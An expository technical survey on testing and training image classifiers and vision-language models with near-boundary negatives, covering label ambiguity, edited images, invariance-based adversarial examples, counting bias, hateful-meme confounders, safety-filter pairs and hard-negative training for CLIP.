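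Steinmann and colleagues curated COCOLogic-V2-FS by hand to remove doubtful pictures before the test. Claude Opus 4.7 still accepted about a fifth of the dataset's near-boundary negatives, and neither a hidden object, such as a traffic light, nor a missing label is likely to explain these errors. However, scores on clear photographs don't show how well a model would do on ordinary ones.

Generated images need checking too. Ogata and colleagues discarded the 31 per cent of their generated images that failed a human check. If they had kept them, and assuming errors were independent, a problem with one positive, one negative and one new image would have had three correct images only about a third of the time (0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69).

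### When people disagree about the label

Some labels are uncertain even when the object is clearly visible. Neuhaus and Hein found that COCO's annotators were inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a "bear", a motorcycle is a motorised "bicycle" and an airport vehicle is a "car". These choices can change an image's label under a rule. Single Mode Traffic allows only one kind of vehicle, so a photograph of an airport vehicle beside a bus is a positive under one definition of "car" and a near-boundary negative under another.

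Penquitt and colleagues recorded such disagreements by having at least 11 annotators choose a class for each object and using the shares of their votes as a "soft label". When experts judged a COCO object's class clearly correct, that class still received only 74 per cent of the vote on average. Annotators also tended to accept the class the interface suggested. For kitchen objects, suggesting a class raised its share of the vote by 16.8 percentage points, though a statistical correction reduced this increase to 7.2 points.

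This is a particular problem for Three of a Kind, which requires exactly three bowls or exactly three cups. Suppose a picture shows a table with two obvious cups and a third object that six of 11 annotators call a cup and five call a bowl. A majority vote makes the picture a positive, but it would have been a near-boundary negative if one of the six had called the object a bowl. A model's answer to this picture is almost no evidence of whether it learned to count to three.

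Neuhaus and Hein removed ambiguous cases from their corrected test. A tester could keep them and score each model twice, counting every ambiguous case first as a yes and then as a no. For objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, COCO's "no" label was clearly right in 90.5 per cent of cases, clearly wrong in 2.2 per cent and ambiguous in 7.3 per cent. A model that made no clear mistakes on these cases could therefore score from 90.5 to 97.8 per cent against the original labels, depending only on how it applied words such as "car" and "bicycle".

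## Images edited to change the correct label

Two photographs from a collection that differ by one literal usually differ in many other ways, so it is hard to tell which difference changed a classifier's answer. Editing removes this doubt. For example, the tester takes a photograph of a bus beside a traffic light and paints out only the light.

The original and the edited image have opposite correct labels, so a classifier that gives both the same answer is wrong about one of them. If it accepts the original and rejects the edited image, the edit caused the change in its answer, because nothing else differs.

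### What editing costs

Painting out a traffic light can leave a smudge or an odd patch of sky, and a classifier may change its answer because of that mark rather than because the light is missing. The tester can check for this by painting out something irrelevant to the rule, such as a bench. The correct label then stays the same, so the classifier's answer should too.

Editing programs also fail often. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, used one to turn prohibited images into harmless ones. An automatic check rejected 72 per cent of the edits and the researchers then rejected 23 per cent of the rest, so about 22 per cent of all the edits remained (0.28 × 0.77). The remaining edits are not a random sample, because some changes are much easier to make than others.

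The model that edits the images may have the same weakness as the models being tested. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, and it often drew the usual four. Without a human check, such an image would be labeled as having five rings, and a model that correctly counted four would be marked wrong.

Some edits produce scenes that rarely occur, such as a dog with five legs. Miscounting the legs is weaker evidence of how a model would do on everyday photographs than an error on an ordinary scene, such as a street with no traffic light. Other edits leave an image halfway between two classes, where people disagree about the label.

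### Two opposite failures

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways a classifier can go wrong when someone changes an image. Let D(x) be the classifier's answer for image x, and o(x) the correct answer according to an oracle, such as a person. Suppose the classifier is right about x, and someone changes x into x*.

| Failure | Classifier's answer | Correct answer |
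|---|---|---|
| Too sensitive | changes: D(x*) ≠ D(x) | stays the same: o(x*) = o(x) |
| Too invariant | stays the same: D(x*) = D(x) | changes: o(x*) ≠ o(x) |

The first failure is the ordinary adversarial example, such as a bus that the classifier labels an ostrich after someone adds faint noise to the image. The second occurs when someone paints out the traffic light and the classifier still accepts the image of the street. Jacobsen and colleagues call the resulting image an invariance-based adversarial example.

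The same mistake can count as too much invariance or too much sensitivity, depending on which image it is compared with. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts an edited image of a street with a bus and no traffic light. Compared with the same street before the edit, the classifier was too invariant, because it kept its answer when the correct one changed. Compared with another image of a bus without a light that it correctly rejected, it was too sensitive, because its answer changed and the correct one did not.

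To find out how much of an image could change without affecting the answer, the researchers built a network that also runs backwards. It turns a photograph into a list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the photograph exactly. One thousand of the numbers are scores for the categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first in all 1,000 categories.

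This network had an error rate of 29.5 per cent on ImageNet, close to the 28.7 per cent of VGG19, a standard network. The researchers also adjusted pixels step by step until an ordinary ResNet-152 gave matching scores to photographs that looked different.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of this failure to cross-entropy loss, because it does not train a network to use every feature that bears on the label. In one experiment, they trained a network to distinguish points on a small sphere from points on a large one. It classified every test point correctly, yet the researchers could move a point from one sphere to the other without changing the network's prediction. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers that the first ignored, did not have this weakness in the same region, so the missing information was available to the network.

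### Digits that people relabeled

If an edit can be any size, excessive invariance is trivial to find, because any misclassified image of another class will do. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) therefore limited how much they changed images from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They limited either the number of pixels changed or the change to any single pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart.

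Their automatic method for the first kind had three steps:

1. For a test digit such as an 8, search the training images of other digits, slightly rotated or shifted, for the closest match. This might be a 3.
2. Find the pixels where the two images differ and group them into clusters.
3. Apply only some of the clusters to the 8, so that it becomes a 3 with as little change as possible.

Successful edits of this kind changed a median of 25 out of 784 pixels. The researchers used a simpler automatic method for the second kind of limit, and one researcher also edited digits by hand.

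Forty people then each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An edit succeeded if at least 70 per cent of people gave the digit the same new label.

| Edit | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, automatic | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

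Everyone agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. Of the 100 digits with a few changed pixels, 55 took on a new label, 34 kept their old one, and the rest had no agreed label. The paper reports 18 in this last group, but the other two counts leave only 11. A classifier's answer on a digit with no agreed label can't be called right or wrong.

The researchers compared models with people only on the successful edits. Several of the models had been trained adversarially, meaning that an algorithm searched for small changes to an image that would alter the network's answer, then trained the network to keep the original label.

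| Model | A few pixels | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total change | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

All of them classified 99 per cent of unaltered digits correctly. Two other defended models also agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did on every kind of edit. Some of these edits go beyond what a given defence was meant to withstand, but the first adversarially trained network scored zero even on edits within its limit.

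The ordinary network does worse at 0.3 than at 0.4 because smaller edits are less likely to change any model's answer. These figures also come from few digits. The percentages in the 0.3 column are consistent with the ordinary network getting 7 of 21 digits right and the adversarially trained one getting none. If the two were equally good, all seven disagreements would favor the same network only 1.6 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5⁷), so the difference is probably real.

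### When robustness goes too far

The defended models did worse because they kept the same answer when the correct answer had changed. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to x that changes its correct label, and suppose a network keeps its answer for every change up to size ε.

- If ε is larger than ε*, at least one image within range has a different correct label. The network gives it the same answer as x, so it is wrong about one of them.
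- If ε is smaller than ε*, nothing forces this error. But the network may still change its answer after a larger change that leaves the correct label alone, such as brightening the whole picture.

A traffic light in a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels might cover 1,000 pixels, or 0.3 per cent of the image. A network guaranteed to keep its answer when up to 1 per cent of pixels change would have to give the same answer after the light was painted out. Brightening the photograph changes every pixel but not the correct label, so any limit on the number of changed pixels that allows brightening also allows removing the light.

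A better measure of edit size would help only if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the images, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by comparing it with one labeled example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest example.

Another group's network came with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87 per cent of test digits, it would give the original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic edits of that size, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63 per cent (60 in the paper's introduction). A network that never changed its answer would also score 63 per cent, since 37 of the edits had changed the label. On the hand-edited digits, the network's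 labels matched people's 12 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even where people no longer agreed with that label.

Ordinary testing misses this because MNIST has few digits so close to another class. A network can rely on a shortcut that still works under large changes. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, but would be a poor one for digits in general.

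Even networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 per pixel did worse on the edited digits than the ordinary network. Rotating and shifting the training digits reduced but did not eliminate the problem. These scores are from 2020 and concern simple digits, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because no other image task then had strongly robust models. The argument about ε and ε* applies to any image, but it does not determine how much excessive robustness harms a classifier of photographs.

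### Familiar objects with one feature altered

A vision-language model can also keep its answer because it has learned what the object normally looks like. Under the rule "an animal with exactly four legs", a dog with five legs is a near-boundary negative. A model that recognises the dog and answers from the usual number of legs will wrongly accept it.

Vo and colleagues made such images for seven subjects. For the animals, a language model listed 100 well-known species, and an image generator drew each from the side and then added a leg. The researchers kept 91 animals whose extra leg was clearly visible. They also changed the number of stripes or points in logos, the stars and stripes on flags, the pieces on chessboards, and the rows and columns of game boards.

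All five models correctly named the subject and answered the counting question on every one of 66 unaltered images. The middle column below gives their average on the altered versions. The last column comes from *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026), which tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four of the same subjects.

| Altered subject | Five models, 2025 | 14 models, 2026 |
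|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 25.9% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 11.4% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | not tested |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | not tested |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | not tested |

The middle column averages 17.05 per cent, which slightly overstates performance because the illusions are yes-or-no questions and half of their images are unaltered. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4 per cent. About three quarters of all answers would have been right for the familiar version.

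Vo and colleagues also asked the models directly, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" and similar questions about the other subjects. The models were 100 per cent accurate on the original images and 25 per cent accurate on the altered ones.

Poor perception explains some of the models' errors. Their accuracy was 0.4 per cent on car logos and 17.6 per cent on shoe logos, probably because a logo takes up less of a picture of a car. People under time pressure scored between about 45 and 96 per cent, so parts of the test are hard to do quickly. But a simple classifier trained on the output of the models' vision encoders got the number of legs right 95 per cent of the time, which means the encoders had captured the extra leg. When the researchers removed the backgrounds, the models' accuracy rose to 38 per cent and the share of familiar answers fell from 76 to 35 per cent.

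### Retests in 2026

Accuracy on the four repeated subjects, weighted by the number of images, was about 5 per cent for the five models of 2025 and 11.6 per cent for Alam's 14. The difference is weak evidence of progress, because ten of the 14 are fairly small open models, and Vo and colleagues had found that smaller models in two families were less biased than larger ones. Alam also turned the images upside down and asked the models to count "ITEMs" instead of legs or stripes. Accuracy rose for every model, to 20.7 per cent on average, although these changes did not make counting easier.

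*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger set with mostly small counts, so that weak counting would be a less likely explanation for errors. The set has 554 pairs of images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The edits leave the background, lighting and viewpoint unchanged, and the researchers checked every image by eye.

| | Unaltered images | Altered images |
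|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| 16 models, average | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | not given separately | 64.6% |

The scores are for questions with four options, so guessing would give 25 per cent. But accuracy on altered images was nearly as high, at 46.8 per cent, when the models had to supply the number themselves. The human figures are majority votes of 25 people per image, which hide individual mistakes, so a single hurried person would do somewhat worse.

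The models wrongly gave the familiar number for 39.1 per cent of altered images and some other wrong number for 11.4 per cent. If they were merely bad at counting, their errors would have been spread more evenly. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture, rather than the word, seems to prompt the models to recall the number.

Removing a part misled the models more often than adding one. They gave the familiar number for 64 to 67 per cent of images with a part missing, compared with 22 to 36 per cent with parts added. This matters for near-boundary negatives because many of them are positives with one required object missing.

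Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these scores. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy by only 3.8 points, but the researchers did not test this on the two commercial models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Warning all the models that some images had been altered raised the average score to 53.8 per cent.

Letting a model compare the two versions doesn't solve the problem either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly 26.7 per cent of the time when it saw the original and altered images together, 11.6 percentage points more often than when it saw the altered image alone.

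### The same picture under the opposite rule

Changing the rule can also change the correct label, without any edit to the picture. Alam showed the 14 models finished boards from four games, including tic-tac-toe, and asked who had won or lost. Half of the questions used the usual rule, and in the other half the prompt reversed it, so that a player with three in a row lost.

Accuracy averaged 67.1 per cent under the usual rules and 52.5 per cent under the reversed ones, where guessing would give about 50. Because both questions used the same boards, neither editing flaws nor a difference in visibility can explain the gap. Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words KAP and POM, and accuracy was 65.4 per cent under the usual rules and 63.1 per cent under the reversed ones. When the prompt added that KAP meant a favorable outcome, accuracy under the reversed rules fell to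 53.5 per cent. The models could follow the reversed rules, but much less reliably when the wording suggested the usual ones.

### Hateful memes and their harmless counterparts

For an image filter, a positive is a prohibited image, and near-boundary negatives are harmless images that resemble one. A filter that defines prohibited images too broadly will block these harmless images. A filter that relies only on obvious signs will miss prohibited images that differ from harmless ones in a small detail.

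Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, built an early test of this kind at Facebook. A meme combines a picture with a line of text, and the two can be insulting together even when each is harmless alone. In their example, the line "love the way you smell today" appears over a picture of a skunk. For each hateful meme, trained annotators looked for a benign confounder, the smallest replacement of the picture or the text that would make the meme harmless. In the skunk example, they could replace the skunk with roses or change the text to a plain remark about how skunks smell.

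The test set is half hateful and half harmless. Benign confounders make up 40 per cent of it and unrelated harmless memes 10 per cent, so four fifths of the negatives are close to a positive. A model that uses only the text must give the same answer to a hateful meme and to its harmless copy with a new picture, so it gets one of the two wrong. If the test set includes every such copy and its original, these pairs make up 40 per cent of it, and the model's accuracy can be at most 80 per cent. The same limit applies to a model that uses only the picture.

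The best text-only model scored 62.8 per cent and the best model that used both text and picture scored 69.5, while people scored 84.7. These results are now dated, and Kiela and colleagues reported accuracy and a measure of ranking, neither of which separates missed hate from wrongly blocked memes. The labels are also uncertain, since people trained on the definition of hate speech disagreed with about 15 per cent of them.

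The confounders may have introduced their own shortcut. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020), annotators made most of the hateful memes harmless by replacing the text with a description of the picture. A model trained on these memes could learn that caption-like text is harmless. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) describes how later versions of the test added confounders that one model, VisualBERT, had got wrong. These additions make the test harder but also tailor it to VisualBERT's mistakes.

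### Prohibited images made harmless

Helbling and colleagues applied the same idea to pictures without text. They started with images from LlavaGuard, a collection in which each image comes with a written safety policy and an explanation of why the image breaks it. GPT-4o wrote an instruction for removing the feature that broke the policy, and an editing program carried it out. GPT-4o then answered yes-or-no questions about the edited image to check that only the intended details had changed, and the researchers inspected the results afterward. They only edited harmful images into safe ones, so the project created no new harmful images. The final set has 1,510 pairs across categories such as hate, violence and sexual content.

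Eight vision-language models received each image with its policy and judged whether the image broke it. Helbling and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged images that really are prohibited, and recall, the share of prohibited images that the model flags. Missed harm is 1 − recall. Because the test has equal numbers of prohibited and harmless images, the share of harmless images wrongly blocked is

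recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The table compares the edited pairs with a balanced selection of ordinary LlavaGuard images.

| Model | Harm missed, LlavaGuard (%) | Harm missed, SafetyPairs (%) | Wrongly blocked, LlavaGuard (%) | Wrongly blocked, SafetyPairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 32.6 | 38.3 | 21.6 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.5 | 63.0 | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| InternVL3 8B | 53.2 | 62.9 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
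| InternVL3 14B | 68.4 | 79.1 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.1 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.7 | 53.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 48.8 | 56.4 | 16.7 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 60.8 | 9.9 | 13.1 |

Helbling and colleagues conclude that the edited pairs are harder. Accuracy fell for every model, by about 3 points on average, but the drop came from missed harm, which rose by about 8 points. Wrongful blocking fell for six of the eight models. If the models had judged by general resemblance to prohibited images, they should have blocked the edited images more often than ordinary harmless ones.

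The prohibited images in the pairs are unedited LlavaGuard images, so editing can't have made them harder to recognise. Selection is a more likely cause, because the set contains only prohibited images that a small edit could make harmless. In many of these the offending feature is presumably a small detail, so the extra misses would be at least partly due to a failure to see it.

The balance between the two errors varies widely across models. InternVL3 14B wrongly blocks only 5 per cent of the harmless images but misses 79 per cent of the prohibited ones, while Gemma 3 4B wrongly blocks 18 per cent and misses 36 per cent. The number of each error also depends on how many of the images are prohibited. If 100 of 10,000 images were prohibited, and all the harmless ones were as close to the boundary as those tested here, GPT-4o would miss about 61 prohibited images and wrongly block about 1,290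 harmless ones.

When a model failed on a pair, it most often labelled both images harmless. Less often it labelled both prohibited, and least often it got both labels wrong. If this order holds for GPT-4o, its error rates imply that it labelled both images correctly in only 26 to 33 per cent of pairs. Helbling and colleagues found that LLaVA 1.5 made more errors on pairs that its vision encoder represented as more similar, which suggests that some of the details that determine the correct label were lost before the model applied the policy.

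All the harmless images in the set are edited and none of the prohibited ones are, so a classifier trained on it could learn to detect traces of editing. The eight models were not trained on the set, but it still lacks a control. Prohibited images with an irrelevant object removed would show whether editing alone makes a model more likely to judge an image harmless.

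## Training with near-boundary negatives

Training on near-boundary negatives may not stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues trained 12 models on COCOLogic-V2, which has at least 300 training photographs for 33 of its 40 near-boundary types. In the test, 11 of the 12 models still rejected fewer than half of the near-boundary negatives.

Part of the reason is that these photographs have little weight in training. If each of the 481 photographs with both a dog and a car counted ten times, learning to reject them for Either Dog or Car would remove 51 per cent of the initial loss instead of 13 per cent. But a network might just memorise the repeated photographs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find or make new difficult negatives.

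### Hard negative mining

Hard negative mining searches a large collection for negatives that the current classifier gets wrong. For the traffic light rule it would work like this:

1. Train a classifier on the positives and a random sample of the negatives.
2. Run it on a large pool of other photographs labeled "no", and collect the false alarms, which are the ones it accepts.
3. Add the false alarms to the training set and train again.
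4. Repeat with the new classifier until it produces few new false alarms.

A classifier that has learned "busy street" accepts streets with a bus but no traffic light, and streets with only cars. Once the training set includes many of these images as negatives, "busy street" no longer fits the labels well. The method needs no list of concepts, so it can also find mistakes that flipping literals would not target, such as beach scenes that a classifier accepts for Surf Trip because they show water.

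But it collects only the images the current classifier gets wrong. The first round would miss the picture of the train in open country, which is near the rule boundary, because this classifier already rejects it. If the second classifier accepts every train, the second round can find that picture.

*VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) describes hard negatives as examples that differ in meaning but have similar embeddings in the model. Which examples qualify depends on what the encoder represents. If it barely represents traffic lights, an image of a street with a light and one without will have similar embeddings, which makes the image without the light a useful negative. But a classifier that receives only those embeddings may be unable to separate the two images.

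### Mined negatives that are really positives

Mining also collects mislabeled photographs. When an object often appears with the others in a picture, 2.2 per cent of COCO's labels marking it as absent are clearly wrong. Suppose a pool has 10,000 photographs labeled as having a bus and no traffic light, and 220 of them do show a light. If the classifier accepts 90 per cent of real positives, mining collects 198 of those 220. The number of real negatives collected depends on how well the classifier has learned to reject them.

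| Real negatives wrongly accepted | Real negatives collected | Hidden positives collected | Hidden positives as a share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,956 | 198 | 9% |
| 5% | 489 | 198 | 29% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 67% |

Training on the hidden positives labeled as negatives would teach the classifier to ignore the small or distant lights that annotators tend to miss. So someone needs to check the mined pictures for them before adding the pictures to the training set, especially in later rounds, when hidden positives make up more of the collection.

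### The theoretical case for near misses

Winston's program learned one condition from each near miss, which suggests that near misses are efficient training examples. Gurevich, Markovitch and Rivlin (2006), in *Active Learning with near Misses*, generated them automatically for visual concepts in range images, where each pixel records a distance. They found that changing an example's list of features caused problems in some domains, perhaps because many such lists describe no possible object. They instead modified the example itself, as one might remove a leg from a chair, and estimated how useful each result would be using standard measures from active learning, in which the learner chooses its own examples.

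Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, calculate how much such examples can help. In their simplest case, a number between 0 and 1 is positive if it is at or below an unknown threshold. The learner picks a number and gets its label. With labels alone, the best it can do is halve the interval that could contain the threshold each time.

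If the learner also gets the closest number with the opposite label, one question is enough to find the threshold. For example, it asks about 0.2, is told "yes", and gets 0.61 as the closest negative, so the threshold must be 0.61. (Strictly, 0.61 is the point where the label changes.) This works only because the learner knows that 0.61 is the closest negative. If it knew only that 0.61 was some negative, the threshold could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.61. Mansouri and colleagues show that, for thresholds, an opposite example that is merely within some chosen distance gives no real saving.

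The same reasoning works for a rule that only requires certain objects to be present. The learner asks about a picture with no objects, and the closest positive example contains the required objects and nothing else. But Mansouri and colleagues warn that a distance that suits one class of rules can mislead when the rules are represented slightly differently.

A teacher can rarely supply the exact closest example. Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples*, therefore let it be off by up to f(r), where r is the distance between the learner's chosen point and the boundary. If f(r) is r²/4, for instance, points near the boundary get much more accurate partners. Their formula for thresholds then gives the following:

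| Questions asked | Interval left by halving | Interval left with imperfect contrastive examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.00016 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.0000000016 |

Their other results concern half-spaces, which are the rules that a linear predictor can express. The learner asks about the centre of the space, then about each contrastive example it receives, getting closer to the boundary each time. The line between the last point and its contrastive example crosses the boundary almost at a right angle, so it shows which way the boundary faces. With three inputs and a permitted error of ε, the number of questions grows no faster than log log(1/ε). Without contrastive examples, it grows at least as fast as the square root of 1/ε.

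An ordinary classifier in training asks no questions and has to use the examples it gets. Contrastive partners still help a learner like this, but less. Among 100 random numbers, the positive nearest the threshold is typically about 0.01 away, and its partner is then within 0.000025. (The paper's printed bound takes the smaller of two quantities where this argument needs the larger, which would remove the gain.)

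These results rest on several assumptions:

- The learner can represent the true rule, which a linear predictor often can't.
- The learner knows how the teacher chooses contrastive examples. In ordinary training, nothing tells the network that a negative is one step away from a particular positive.
- All labels are correct, and the points are spread evenly over a bounded region.
- Contrastive examples are close to the boundary in the same space in which the learner works, whereas photographs one literal apart may be far apart in pixels.

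Ravari and colleagues also consider partners that are accurate only on average. With such partners, the learner's error after a fixed number of questions is usually small but occasionally very large.

The multilayer model with oracle concepts came closest to meeting these assumptions and was the only one that learned nearly all the rules. A model therefore probably learns a rule from near-boundary negatives when it can detect which condition has changed.

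### False captions that models can spot without the picture

Most of the evidence on training with near-boundary negatives comes from models like CLIP, and the altered item is usually a caption. CLIP trains on batches of captioned pictures and has to match each picture to its caption. *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that captions are usually long and detailed enough for a model to do this using individual words, ignoring how they fit together. The model can then confuse "a man in a red shirt next to a gray horse" with "a man in a gray shirt next to a red horse".

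NegCLIP is a version of CLIP trained with an added false caption for each picture, made by swapping words in the true one. Models trained this way did much better on tests with similar false captions. But Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found that these tests hardly required the picture. Two language programs that never saw the pictures, one rating how plausible a sentence is and the other checking its grammar, beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten test tasks. They could do this because many of the false captions were as odd as "The grass is eating the horse".

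Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement, also called SugarCrepe, in three stages:

1. ChatGPT wrote false captions that were fluent and made sense.
2. People removed captions that were still true. Changing "child" to "girl" in "a man and a child sitting on a sofa", for example, may not make it false.
3. A program removed examples until the true caption was the more plausible or more grammatical one no more often than the false caption was.

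The blind programs scored between 49 and 50 per cent on the remaining 7,512 examples, where guessing would score 50. The researchers then trained versions of CLIP, each with one kind of false caption made by the older methods, and tested each version on several kinds of false caption.

| False captions used in training | Old tests: replaced word (%) | Old tests: swapped words (%) | Old tests: added "no" or "not" (%) | SugarCrepe: replaced word (%) | SugarCrepe: swapped words (%) |
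|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 77.1 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| replaced word | 94.5 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 74.9 |
| swapped words | 82.9 | 94.5 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 76.2 |
| added "no" or "not" | 77.2 | 68.9 | 99.5 | 85.0 | 70.3 |
| people, for comparison | 95.3 | 100 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 99.5 |

The model trained on negated captions did as well as people on negated captions but barely improved on any other kind. It had probably learned to treat any caption containing "no" or "not" as false.

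The model trained on replaced words had never trained on swaps, yet its accuracy on swapped words rose by 21 points on the old tests. On SugarCrepe, the gain was only 4 points. Most of the apparent generalisation must have come from oddities that the old methods left in both kinds of caption.

### Harmless rewordings

Even when false captions are better written, a model can learn to detect alterations instead of checking whether the caption is true if every altered caption in training is false. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested for this by adding hard positives, which are captions that stay true after a similarly small change. For "cutting board next to pan", the hard negative is "cutting board far from pan" and the hard positive is "cutting board near pan". They made 27,443 hard positives by replacing a word or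 phrase and 28,748 by swapping phrases.

A model passes an item if it scores both true captions higher than the false one. A model that guessed would pass a third of the items. The table shows results for replaced words. The third column can be calculated from the other two and the paper's figures for how often the false caption ranked between the two true ones.

| Model | Original beats false caption (%) | Rewording beats false caption (%) | Both beat it (%) |
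|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 55.2 | 46.8 |
| DAC-LLM, trained with hard negatives | 87.6 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| Kamath and colleagues' model, hard negatives only | 73.9 | 58.5 | 55.7 |
| The same, with hard positives added | 69.0 | 63.9 | 58.0 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 97 |

DAC-LLM gained 26 points over CLIP on the usual test, but it did no better than chance when the true caption was also reworded. On average, it scored reworded true captions slightly lower than false ones (0.131 against 0.134), while the original captions averaged 0.160.

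Hard negatives do not always cause this harm, however. Kamath and colleagues' own model improved on rewordings even without hard positives. On swapped phrases, DAC-LLM passed 61.1 per cent of items and CLIP passed 49.6 per cent, and adding hard positives to Kamath and colleagues' model made almost no difference. The evidence that hard negatives teach models to reject harmless changes is therefore strong for replaced words in some models, but weak for swaps.

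Training on hard positives also failed to transfer between swaps and replacements. A model trained with hard negatives and hard positives made only by swapping passed 51.6 per cent of the items with replaced words, compared with 58.0 per cent for the model trained on both kinds. A model trained only on hard positives did worse than CLIP on the usual test, probably because it had learned to ignore small changes.

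### Later methods

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) added a second true caption, in different words, to each SugarCrepe item. Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compared models on both tests and introduced a training method called CLIC. CLIC joins two photographs side by side and pairs the joined image with four true captions, one of which repeats another's sentences in a different order. It makes a false caption by swapping a word between the two photographs' captions.

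| Model | SugarCrepe, replaced word (%) | SugarCrepe++, replaced word (%) | SugarCrepe++, swapped words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0 | 69.5 | 45.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 89.4 | 53.7 | 32.2 |
| NegCLIP | 85.4 | 70.5 | 56.4 |
| CLIC, trained on web images | 84.0 | 75.6 | 61.1 |

DAC-LLM has the highest score on SugarCrepe and the lowest on SugarCrepe++. NegCLIP improves on both, but Peleg and colleagues caution that models trained on COCO may have an advantage on these tests, which both use COCO pictures and captions.

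Pham and colleagues break each caption into short phrases such as "a red couch" and train the model to match the picture to every phrase, without using false captions. Many pictures contain a couch and something red, so recognising the two words separately is not enough to match the phrase. Compared with ordinary training of the same model on the same data, this method raised accuracy on SugarCrepe++ from 73.5 to 79.7 per cent for replaced words and from 49.8 to 55.2 for swaps, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 75.9 to 73.5 per cent. NegCLIP scores 55.7 per cent on ImageNet and DAC-LLM 51.1, compared with 63.3 for the original CLIP of the same size.

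So hard negatives aren't needed for progress on these tests. They aren't necessarily harmful when used alongside true captions, since CLIC gained 6 points over CLIP on replaced words and 15 on swaps. The two methods started from different models, so their gains are only roughly comparable.

The starting model may matter more than either method. On Winoground, where a model must match two pictures to two captions made of the same words, CLIP gets 8.7 per cent of the sets entirely right and the best version of CLIC gets 10.7 per cent. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports that SCRAMBLe reached 54.8 per cent in 2025 by training a larger, text-generating model on hard negatives. It also reports 66.0 per cent without retraining, which it credits partly to a sufficiently capable base model.

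### Choosing negatives for training and testing

For a photograph classifier, the counterpart of a hard positive is a picture that still satisfies the rule after a small change. If the training set includes streets with the traffic light painted out, it should also include streets with the light left in and a bench painted out. Otherwise, signs of editing would predict a "no" label. Unedited positives with one bus, one traffic light and little else can also help, by showing the classifier that a quiet scene can satisfy the rule. The exact balance may not matter much. When Kamath and colleagues varied the weight of the hard negatives between a quarter and the full amount, their models passed between 55.5 and 58.0 per cent of the replaced-word items.

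Testing should include types of negative the classifier never saw in training. COCOLogic-V2 uses the same 40 types for training and testing, so a high score after training on them would not show whether the classifier can handle a new type. For the traffic light rule, one could train on pictures of buses and bicycles without a traffic light, then test on pictures of trains without one. A classifier that had learned the light is necessary should reject the train pictures. Since a picture can belong to more than one type, the training set must also leave out any picture with a train and no light, even if it also shows a bus.

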